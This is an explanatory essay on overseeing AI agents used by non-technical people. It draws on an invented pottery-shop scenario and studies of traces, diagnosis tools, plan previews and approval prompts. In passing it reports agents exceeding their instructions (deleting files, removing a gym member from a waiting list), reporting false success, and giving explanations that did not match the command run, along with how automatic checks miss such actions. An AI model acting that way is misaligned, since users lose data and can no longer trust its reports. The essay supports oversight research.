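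Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, hides an item and erases it only after a set period, as a trash folder does. It protects only against deletion, so if an agent replaces a customer's phone number with a wrong one, the old number won't be in the trash. Some commands also bypass delayed deletion, as happened with the photographs and the Antigravity drive.

A compensating action is a new action meant to offset an earlier one, such as a correction sent after a mistaken email. It doesn't restore what was there before, and it often depends on other people or on somebody else's system. In one of the Carnegie Mellon incidents, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member, who had never used the agent, from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. A backup on the user's computer wouldn't have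 helped, because the list belonged to the gym.

### Five mistakes in the pottery shop

Suppose the owner asks the agent to cancel one class on Saturday, and it misinterprets this as all of Saturday's classes. In one afternoon it edits the booking page, deletes an order file that it treats as belonging to a cancelled class, changes the bookings in the database, emails sixty customers and refunds four of them.

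| Action | File checkpoint | Version history | Database backup | Delayed deletion | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the booking page | Yes | Yes, if a service stores earlier versions of the page | No | No | Edit it again |
| Delete an order file | Yes, if it covers the orders folder | Only if the service also keeps deleted files | No | Yes, within the time limit, unless the command bypassed it | Rebuild the file from emails or paper |
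| Change the database | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, but newer bookings may go too | Only for deleted records, if the app keeps them | Correct the bookings one by one |
| Email sixty customers | No | No | No | No | Send a correction |
| Refund four customers | No | No | No | No | Ask them to pay again |

No single method can undo everything the agent did that afternoon. Compensation is the only option left for the emails and refunds. Some email services hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can call it back, which helps someone who spots a typing error immediately but is much less useful to someone who finds out an hour later. A payment company might be able to cancel a refund that is still pending. Otherwise, the four customers have their money, and the owner has to explain what happened to each of them.

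The methods can also interfere with one another. If she restores the database to its state at noon, it will no longer show the four refunds already paid, so she might pay them again. If the app sends a confirmation for every booking it hasn't marked as confirmed, the restored records could set off a second round of emails. If the agent had added a field for the number of seats in each booking and she returns only the page to an earlier checkpoint, the old page won't fill in that field. Before restoring anything, she should write down or export what has happened since the saved state, starting with payments.

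### How long the chance lasts

Most of these methods have a time limit, so a failure becomes harder to reverse the longer it goes undetected. Railway's delay protects a deleted volume for two days. Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. If a business uses Google Workspace, an administrator can recover messages for 25 days after their permanent deletion, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. If the agent trashes a supplier's invoice on 1 March, the owner can recover it herself until the end of the month, and an administrator can until about 25 April. If she first looks for it when she does her accounts in June, neither of them can recover it.

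She could set each time limit by how soon she would notice a loss. Two days is plenty for the booking page, since customers would complain by the evening. She might not open old orders for a year, so a yearly copy of that folder on a disk she keeps in a drawer would protect her better than any trash folder. She should open a few of the copied files, because an untested backup may turn out to be empty.

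Asking the agent that caused the damage to repair it is risky, though it is the obvious choice. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He works for the company whose API carried out the PocketOS deletion, so he has some interest in blaming agents, but the benchmark in which repairs sometimes broke working features supports his claim. It seems safer to stop the agent first and ask it only for a list of what it changed, then check the trash and the provider's recovery page. If a file deleted from her own disk bypassed the trash, she should stop using the computer so that nothing overwrites it.

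The sixty customers shouldn't have to wait for any of this. If the backup is safe, the database will be no harder to restore in an hour, but every hour without a correction gives more people time to make other plans for Saturday.

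## Do logs and explanations help a user who cannot read code?

Once the pottery shop's owner has stopped the agent and restored what she can, she may want to know what it did. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists "limited visibility" as one of 12 failure modes, in which people can't tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. The trace records most of this, but in a form meant for programmers. A product can show her the trace, have a model summarise it, or have a model diagnose the failure. Each option gives her less to read than the one before, but she has to take more on trust.

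### A trace and its summary

This invented extract comes from the job of tidying the orders folder:

```
14  text    Several orders appear twice. I'll remove the duplicates.
15  call    find_matches(folder="Old orders", same=["surname","item","month"])
15  result  31 matches
16  call    delete_files(matches, permanent=true)
16  prompt  "Delete 31 duplicate files?"   Answer: yes
16  result  31 files deleted
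17  call    count_files(folder="Old orders")
17  result  381
```

"Text" marks words the model wrote, "call" marks a tool call, and "result" marks what the tool returned. A plain-language summary might read: "The agent found 31 duplicate orders and deleted them with your permission. The folder now contains 381 files."

The owner can read that summary in five seconds, and both numbers are right, but it leaves out what she would need to find a mistake.

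| In the trace | In the summary | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compared only surname, item and month | "Duplicate orders" | Two customers called Miller who each bought a blue bowl in March would count as one |
| `permanent=true` | "Deleted" | The files are not in the trash |
| No call that opens a file | Nothing | The agent never checked whether the orders were the same |

Readers may not notice such gaps. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research showing that people can interpret AI explanations differently than intended. It asks whether people who look for a missing detail realise it is missing or assume an answer. The owner could easily assume that "duplicate" means two files with the same order number.

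The trace also mixes two kinds of evidence. Steps 15 to 17 record the calls the harness ran and the results the tools returned. Step 14 records only what the model wrote about why it acted, which could be wrong about the orders or about the reason. If the owner asks next week why the agent deleted the Miller order, the model will write a new explanation, which may not match the old one.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a similar distinction to write explanations for end users. The system divides the user's request into small requirements. For each one, it checks whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, and whether the support for this comes from the agent's own words or from a tool's output. Every positive answer must cite a place in the trace. People and AI judges rated the resulting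 explanations as more faithful and complete than those from a model simply told to explain the trace.

In the pottery shop, the agent treated the files as confirmed duplicates, but its only support was text it had written itself. The system would probably label this step "self grounded" and group it with cases where the agent's behaviour matches the evidence, even though it is the riskiest step in the job for the owner.

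### The experiment with ten non-technical people

A good rating doesn't show that a reader can find the cause of a failure. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, March 2026) tested whether readers could find the cause in a small experiment on explainable AI (XAI). Joshi built a coding agent on GPT-4 and ran it 87 times on short programming problems, varying the difficulty, the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts allowed. The agent failed 32 times. A second system turned records of failed runs into reports, each with a diagram of the steps, an explanation of the cause, the smallest change that would have led to success, and recommended fixes.

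The participants were ten software developers and ten people who worked in product management, design or data annotation. Each saw three different failures, one in each format, in random order. The first format was the raw trace. The second was the trace plus an explanation from a general model. Participants chose the model and asked it why the agent had failed and how to fix it. The third was the structured report. Participants then said what went wrong, why it happened and what would fix it. Two expert reviewers rated the proposed fixes.

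| Average result | Raw trace | Trace plus a general model's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical: accuracy on the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Non-technical: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Non-technical: quality of the fix (1 to 5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Non-technical: confidence (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Technical: accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |

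If these figures are roughly right, a raw trace is nearly useless to someone who can't read code. The larger improvement came from asking a general model to explain the trace, which requires no special product. With that help, the non-technical group did better than developers who had only the trace. But one of the non-technical participants complained that after reading such explanations, "I still don't know what to tell my team to change". The structured report's recommendations seem to have helped with that.

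The study is too weak to put much trust in the exact figures. Joshi, its only author, also built the system that came out best. Each group had only ten people, who each saw one failure per format. Joshi doesn't explain the scoring, but the averages of 18%, 52% and 76% must include partial credit, because marking ten answers simply right or wrong would give multiples of 10%. It is also unclear whether each failure appeared equally often in each format. If the structured reports covered easier failures, that could account for some of the gain.

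The failures were also unusual. In 18 of the 32, the agent ran out of attempts, and some runs allowed only one or two. "Allow more attempts" would often be a good answer for those failures, but it wouldn't help an owner whose agent worked for two hundred rounds and then reported success. The non-technical participants had jobs outside engineering, but some of them may still have been able to read code.

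Several figures in the paper are inconsistent. Joshi counts one planning failure among the 32 but later attributes 43.8% of failures to planning. The system classified 26 of the 32 failures correctly, which is 81%, not the stated 82.1%. The abstract's claim of 73% more accurate fixes doesn't follow from the published scores, and its 2.8-fold speedup applies only to the developers. These problems don't directly contradict the table's accuracy figures, but they suggest that nobody checked the paper carefully.

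No one seems to have published a replication. In a stronger test, researchers would recruit a few hundred people, confirm that they can't read code, and use long traces from current agents and a published scoring scheme. They should also give some participants a report that names the wrong cause. Joshi's system misclassified six failures, but the paper doesn't specify whether any participants received a wrong report and, if so, whether they noticed.

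### Inspecting, editing and rerunning steps

Unlike a report, a debugger for agents lets the user change a step and see what happens. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers who work with teams of agents. It lists the messages the agents send each other and can run them one at a time. The developer can return to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. This is possible because the tool saves each agent's state, such as which web page it has open, before every message. A chart shows each new attempt beside the old ones.

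In one test, five agents had to find how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. They tended to return the figure for a more famous teammate. The agents produced 71 messages, totaling more than 6,000 words, in reaching the wrong answer.

Six people with computer science backgrounds looked for the errors in this run and a similar one. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. They described the errors just as well with a reduced version of the tool that lacked rewinding, though five of the six preferred the full tool. Eight more people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing an early message. One of them told the agents to sort the table of players before reading it.

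Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. Some sensible edits failed because of how the agents worked. For example, people told the web agent to visit three sites before answering, but it could carry out only one task per instruction. Epperson and colleagues found that steering the agents was easier for people who knew such details.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a similar tool for agents that write software. It shows the harness's exchanges with the model and with the tools side by side, and a language model summarises each event in one sentence. Users can open the full text behind a summary, pause the agent, and edit a prompt or tool call before it takes effect. They can also see how the project's files changed during the run.

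Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates examined the behavior of AI agents, half of them using AgentStepper and half using ordinary log files. Their median scores on 14 questions about what an agent had done were nearly the same, at 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with logs. Participants with AgentStepper did much better at finding faults in the agents' own programs, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts compared with 2 of 12 for those using logs. They also reported much less frustration.

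In one of those faults, a tool returned a success message for an edit that never reached the project's files. People who read the logs saw the success message, while people with AgentStepper could see that no file had changed. So even a recorded result proves only what the tool returned. To confirm that an action took effect, someone has to look at the thing it was meant to change.

The pottery shop's owner could press the same buttons as these participants, but she lacks the knowledge they used. On Hutter and Pradel's questions, people more familiar with agents generally scored higher, whichever method they used. To rewrite a message usefully, she has to guess what a better one would contain, and if the fault is in the harness, only the company that makes it can repair it. Rerunning steps is also riskier on a live booking system than on a question about baseball. Comparing the agent's claims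 with the files might work better for her, because a product can present the result in ordinary terms: "The agent reported that it updated the price list. The price list has not changed since Tuesday."

### Automatic diagnosis

A product could also have a model find the mistake. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) tested this on 102 failed runs of coding agents, averaging about 52 steps. Annotators who knew programming marked the first step where a different action would have led to success. To check these marks, they corrected the marked step in 30 randomly chosen runs and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded.

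TrajAudit uses the output of the failed test to guess which part of the run went wrong. It then hides about 95% of the tool results, keeping mainly code changes and results that contain words such as "error" or "fail". A model then examines the shortened trace and can open any hidden result.

| Measure | TrajAudit | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Found the exact step | 52.0% | 30.4% |
| Found the exact step when also given a correct solution | 49.0% | 38.2% |
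| Came within three steps | 65.7% | 52.0% |
| Explained the cause correctly | 52.9% | 42.4% |

These results, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, are clearly better than those of the earlier methods, but almost half of the explanations were still wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the exact step slightly more often (55.9%) but explained the cause correctly less often (45.9%), so a tool can identify the right step and still give the wrong cause. Newer models may do better at both.

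The shop's owner would probably get worse results from the same method. She has no failed test to give it, and accuracy fell to 34.3% when the researchers removed the step that uses the test's output. Silent failures also leave fewer words like "error" in the trace. Many of her requests are ambiguous, and the researchers discarded 88 of their original 500 runs because the task description was ambiguous.

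### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer can often use a slightly wrong diagnosis because she can read the surrounding steps and find the real mistake. A user who can't read those steps can only accept or ignore the diagnosis.

When TrajAudit chose the wrong step, it chose one that was too late 81% of the time, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. It did worst on mistakes in the first fifth of a run, finding only 19% to 26% of them, depending on the model. This is a serious weakness because the decisive mistake often comes early.

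Suppose the shop's agent decides early on that "eight places" means eight bookings. Much later, it produces an attendance list that shows 11 people in a class of eight. If the owner gets a diagnosis that wrongly places the error in the list and passes it on, the agent changes the list to count bookings instead of people. The list now shows eight, so the owner has lost the clue that could have led her to the cause, and 11 people still turn up on Saturday.

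A wrong explanation can also make a user more certain. Confidence among Joshi's non-technical participants rose from 2.1 to 5.6 out of 7 as the explanations became more polished. This rise was reasonable if the explanations were right, but it isn't known whether confidence would have been lower for wrong ones.

The user can protect herself a little by asking what else she would see if the diagnosis were true. For example, if the page counts bookings instead of people, eight bookings for two people each should let 16 customers into a class. She can try this on a made-up class. Seeing the predicted result won't prove the diagnosis, since another fault could have the same effect, but if the prediction fails, she can avoid making the wrong repair.

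### Showing where a web agent got stuck

A user who cannot read code can still see that an agent pressed the wrong button. In an example from *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), a web agent trying to add adults to a hotel booking pressed the "+" next to "children". But finding such mistakes takes time. The researchers gave six people at a large company, all daily users of language models, recordings of three failed jobs each. They needed about 15 minutes to find the problems and another 15 to write guidance for the agent. That guidance raised the agent's success rate by only about five percentage points.

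ReUseIt first has the agent practise by running the job and several variations of it, five times each. It turns the failures into checks, such as whether a form shows the value just entered, and the successes into fallback steps. In later runs, a model compares screenshots with these checks. If a check fails, the agent tries up to three times to recover. If it still can't continue, it sends the user a message explaining where and why it failed, which of its actions led there, and how the user can help. Across 15 tasks, the success rate rose from 24.2% to 70.1%, according to an AI judge that agreed with a human on 78% of a sample. This method suits searches for flights or news, but the shop's owner wouldn't want an agent to place practice orders for clay.

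Nine people from a large company, including four from the first study, examined recordings and messages from runs with and without ReUseIt. Seven found its messages helpful for understanding the agent's actions and problems, and two were neutral. They offered nine pieces of guidance for the ReUseIt runs and 17 for each of two simpler versions. The difference may partly be because the agent failed less often with ReUseIt, so there was less to correct. The study doesn't report how many of the participants' diagnoses were right.

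These participants were experienced users of language models, so they are not a close match for the shop's owner. But the evidence they looked at was ordinary web pages, which she could also follow. Participants still had to use some judgement when reading the messages. One called the messages a "super set" of the agent's problems and had to work out which suggestions were already in its instructions.

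### What an error message should contain

An error message for someone who can't read code should explain what happened, what changed, what is uncertain and what she can do next. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on non-experts, but the studies give some support for each part. Suppose the owner asks her agent to send 60 reminders for Saturday's class, and the email service refuses the 39th. The message could read:

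> The agent sent 38 of 60 reminders, then stopped because the email service rejected the next one. The bookings are the same as before, and you can't recall the 38 emails that the service accepted. [List of names] Acceptance doesn't mean that an email has arrived. The service gave no reason for the rejection, but the agent's guess is a daily limit. Restarting the whole job would send 38 people a second reminder. Instead, you can check your account's daily limit, then ask the agent to send the other 22.

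An explanation can give the outcome and where the job stopped in its first two sentences. One ReUseIt user wanted a short summary first, with more detail on request, so the explanation can link to the full trace for a programmer to read later.

The harness should fill in "what changed" by comparing the files and records before and after the job. If the model writes this part from memory, it can repeat a false success message, as in the AgentStepper example. The list should include actions the owner can't reverse, because they determine whether she has to contact anyone today.

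The part about uncertainty should separate the recorded refusal from the guess about a daily limit. Marking weaker guesses could also help. Joshi's classifier was right in 19 of the 21 cases where it was highly confident, but in only seven of the other 11, though this is a small sample.

The next step in an explanation has to be something the reader can do. A potter can't act on "Fine-tune the model", one of the recommendations in Joshi's system. The explanation should also warn her about obvious responses that would make things worse, such as, in this case, restarting the whole job.

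An error message appears only if some part of the system detects an error, so there would have been none for the confirmation emails that never arrived. A report that work is finished therefore needs the same four parts, especially because such reports are sometimes false. The owner can ask for any missing part, and for the file, email or booking that each claim refers to. For the orders folder, she would ask for the names of the 31 deleted files. Because she knows her customers, she might recognise that files the agent treated as duplicates belonged to two different customers named Miller.

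## Which previews, permissions and approvals prevent harm?

The pottery shop's owner gets the names of the 31 files only after the agent has deleted them. To prevent the deletion, she would have needed the list beforehand, and the agent would have needed her definition of a duplicate. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) sets out what information a user and an agent should give each other at each stage of a job. It calls the aim "common ground", which here means that the user's request and the agent's actions rest on the same assumptions.

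| Stage | What the user needs to learn | What the agent needs to receive | In the pottery shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | What the agent can do; what it is about to do | The goal; the user's preferences | It will delete 31 files; two orders with the same surname may both be real |
| During | What it is doing now | Corrections | It is comparing surnames and has not opened any orders |
| After | Whether it achieved the goal; any side effects | What to do differently next time | 381 files are left; next time, it should compare order numbers |

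The paper also lists four challenges that apply throughout: letting the user check the agent's behaviour, keeping that behaviour consistent, choosing how much detail to show, and deciding which past interactions to consider. Of these, the amount of detail matters most for approvals. In one invented example, an agent deletes old files without asking, and some turn out to be important project documents. In another, an agent reports every small change to a user's social media schedule, and the user misses the notice that one post will now appear during a sensitive event. The framework draws on earlier research and its authors' experience of building agents, so it is a useful checklist but doesn't show which designs work.

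### Plan previews and dry runs

A plan preview lists an agent's proposed steps and lets the user change them before work starts. A dry run shows what a step would do without carrying it out. For the orders folder, the plan might include "delete duplicate orders", which the owner would accept. A dry run would list the 31 files before they were deleted, so she could still keep them. In the junction incident, a dry run that followed the same folders as the real script would have listed 55,550 files instead of the expected 7,332.

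Dry runs are only possible where software can calculate an action's effects in advance. This is easy for deleting files, but many websites don't offer a way to preview a cancellation. The files or bookings can also change between the dry run and the real run.

User studies have mostly tested plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 crowd workers six everyday tasks, such as making a credit card payment, to complete with an agent in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan, and about half could step in while the agent carried it out, with some able to do both. The plans were flawed for the three riskier tasks and good for the other three.

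Most people trusted the plans whether they were good or flawed. Depending on the task and group, their trust matched the plan's quality 75% to 97% of the time when the plan was good, but only 3% to 27% of the time when it was flawed. Being able to edit a plan did not make people's trust more accurate. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing helped with one bad plan, which put two transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Nobody got the right result when they couldn't edit that plan, and 10% to 13% did when they could. But people also made good plans slightly worse. In one task with a good plan, 89% to 95% of people got the right result when they couldn't edit it, and 75% to 82% did when they could.

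Stepping in during the work helped more consistently, although the effect was statistically significant in only one task, where the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, being able to step in raised the share of correct results in that task from 6% to 23%. This may be because an actual itinerary is easier to compare with a request than a step like "select an itinerary". If so, a dry run should help too, since it also shows concrete results. He and colleagues suggest simulating a whole job before the user decides where to step in, but they did not test this.

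People who took part in both stages also reported more mental effort and were less confident. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so today's agents would make fewer bad plans, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. The researchers did not select participants for programming skill, which makes this study more relevant than most to non-experts.

In *Cocoa* (2024), 16 researchers planned literature searches with an agent and used the plans mainly to steer it. They edited 28 of 86 steps (33%) and took over some steps themselves. They found the tool easier to steer than a chat version, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5, but not significantly more useful. Some ran one step at a time so that they could remove unsuitable papers before the agent built on them. The study did not measure whether participants caught bad plans.

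In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), 12 people ran three jobs at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing the cost of aquarium tickets. Participants often edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. Some caught mistakes while the agent worked, such as looking up Monday prices instead of weekend ones. But one participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". All 12 already knew something about agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to report on the same sessions, adds that they worked for a large technology company.

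The same paper reports a much larger benefit from a simulated user, a language model with access to a human-written plan for each task. The simulated user raised the agent's success rate from 30.3% to 51.9%. However, in 18% of tasks it supplied the final answer because the agent had none, so some of the gain may not come from better oversight. A shop owner would also rarely have a correct plan to compare with the agent's.

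### Rules in a prompt and limits in the software

If the owner writes "never delete anything" in her request, the model will usually follow the instruction, but the instruction can't block a tool call that deletes something. If the harness, the operating system or an online service enforces the limit, that software will block the call whatever the model has written.

DAPLab argues that coding agents treat a user's requirements as preferences, and that the surrounding system should extract the important ones and enforce them. This could have helped with the workshop app that dropped its limit of one slot per speaker. If that rule had been in the database, the database would have rejected a speaker's second slot even after the agent rewrote the page. But a person or model still has to extract the rule correctly. If "eight places" were interpreted as eight bookings, the system would consistently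 enforce the wrong limit.

Suppose the owner wants the agent to read her orders folder, write only to a copy and delete nothing. She can put this in the prompt, or the software can make the original folder read-only and block deletion.

| What the agent tries to do | With a rule in the prompt | With enforced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read an original order | Works | Works |
| Delete an original order | Works if the model breaks the rule | Fails |
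| Delete a file in the copy that is really a link's path to an original | Works if the model doesn't recognise the link | Fails, if the limit covers the file's real location |
| Replace a copied order with an empty file | Works, since the rule mentions only deletion | Works, unless the limit also protects existing files |
| Email an order to a stranger | Works, since the rule doesn't mention email | Works, because folder limits don't cover email |

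Removing the agent's "delete" tool would not be enough if it can still run commands, because a command can delete files too. But a complete ban on deletion would also stop the agent from sorting the copy into subfolders, because common operating systems require much the same permission to move or rename a file as to delete it. It would be simpler to have the agent create new files in an empty folder. The owner could then compare that folder with the untouched originals and remove any duplicates herself.

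The software used in the Magentic-UI study enforces limits of this kind. Its agents work in containers, which separate them from most of the user's computer, and their browser doesn't have the user's logins. The user can also list the websites an agent may visit, and the agent needs approval to visit any other. Online services can set similar limits with access keys that allow only certain actions. But the owner has to know what a key allows, and even PocketOS's founder did not.

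### Why people stop reading approval prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, so users could not start a large job and walk away. People who see dozens of harmless requests get used to clicking "approve", a habit known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

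The company's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. People in a coding study could presumably read at least some code, and someone who can't would have even less information for judging a command.

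Anthropic also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users run about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share rises to more than 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions. Over the same period, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

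People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more, possibly because someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore be moving from approving each action to watching for trouble. The change may not come only from practice, since people who disliked the product probably never reached 750 sessions. A shop owner can turn on automatic approval on her first day, but without knowing code she may not recognise when to interrupt.

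### Two messages for the same action

Suppose a customer, Anna Miller, moves away, and the pottery shop's owner asks the agent to remove her from the database. The agent prepares a command, and the harness asks for approval. The prompt could show the command itself:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Miller';
```

Or it could describe the effects:

> Delete two customers, Anna Miller and Joseph Miller? This also removes Joseph's three upcoming bookings. Neither will get a message. You can restore both from last night's backup, but you would lose today's new bookings.

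The owner can see from the description that Joseph shouldn't be there. Even a programmer couldn't tell from the command how many people it affects, because that depends on what is in the database. The harness can get the number from a dry run. Many databases support transactions, which are groups of changes that can be cancelled together, so the harness can run the deletion inside a transaction, count the affected records and then cancel it.

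The names and numbers in a preview, like those in an error message, should come from the command's measured effects, not from the model's description of them. The Cursor user who lost 128 GB had approved a plain-language explanation that didn't match the command.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of such messages with non-experts. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that its users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people read plans more carefully, but plans also appear less often, cover more decisions and give users more to disagree with. Users may also reject a plan just because they want something changed. A proper test would randomly assign people one of the two messages above, mix a few harmful actions with harmless ones, and count how many of each they reject.

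### What control costs the user

Approvals take time. If a 200-step job needs approval for half its steps and each approval takes ten seconds, the owner spends almost 17 minutes clicking and has to stay at the computer for the whole job. One participant in the Magentic-UI study said watching the agent all the time "defeats the whole purpose".

People also disagree about which actions should require approval. Mozannar and colleagues found that six of the 12 participants considered approval unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it for payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted another option besides "approve" and "reject". Such an option seems especially useful for the Miller request, since the owner would want to remove Anna but keep Joseph.

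Limits on an agent can block useful work. An agent with no internet access can't publish a booking page, and one that can only read bookings can't correct them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, because each new ability needs its own configuration.

Choosing permissions can require technical knowledge that non-experts lack. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule to let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed all programs in languages such as Python, which is practically the same, since a Python program can delete files or run other commands. Many of those users write software for a living, so someone who does not write code is unlikely to see the danger in "always allow Python".

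### Safe defaults

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than letting it grow automatically with the agent's abilities. They can therefore also make the technical choices that users can't. In Magentic-UI, for example, the developers mark each type of action in advance, so users only have to decide about actions that might matter. Scrolling a page never needs approval, uploading a file always does, and a language model judges each button click because it may be irreversible.

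Anthropic's auto mode goes further and replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. The check examines the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong one can't influence the result. If the check blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

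In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. When it missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. This is a particular problem for non-experts because their requests are often vague in this way, and "Tidy the folder" could seem to authorise deleting the 31 files.

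Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic also benefits if people let its agent run for longer, so an independent test would be valuable, preferably on office work. The experiment with dangerous commands is still good evidence that an automatic check protects people better than a long series of prompts.

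A default also applies to people who never think about it. Anthropic kept auto mode optional for large companies at first so their administrators had time to review it. The pottery shop has no administrator, so its owner gets whatever default Anthropic chooses.

### Review by an expert

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The owner can't review a database command herself, but she can pay a programmer to do it. Having the programmer approve every action would be expensive and might not work well, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Using the programmer for a few decisions with large consequences, such as opening the booking page to customers, makes more sense.

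A programmer could also set up the limits. The agent could have its own database account that can read and add bookings but not delete them. Backups could be protected by a password that the agent never receives, and the email service could cap the number of messages per day. This might take an afternoon, and the owner could then approve most requests without having to understand the commands. She would need the programmer again when she connects the agent to another account, because the existing limits would not cover it.
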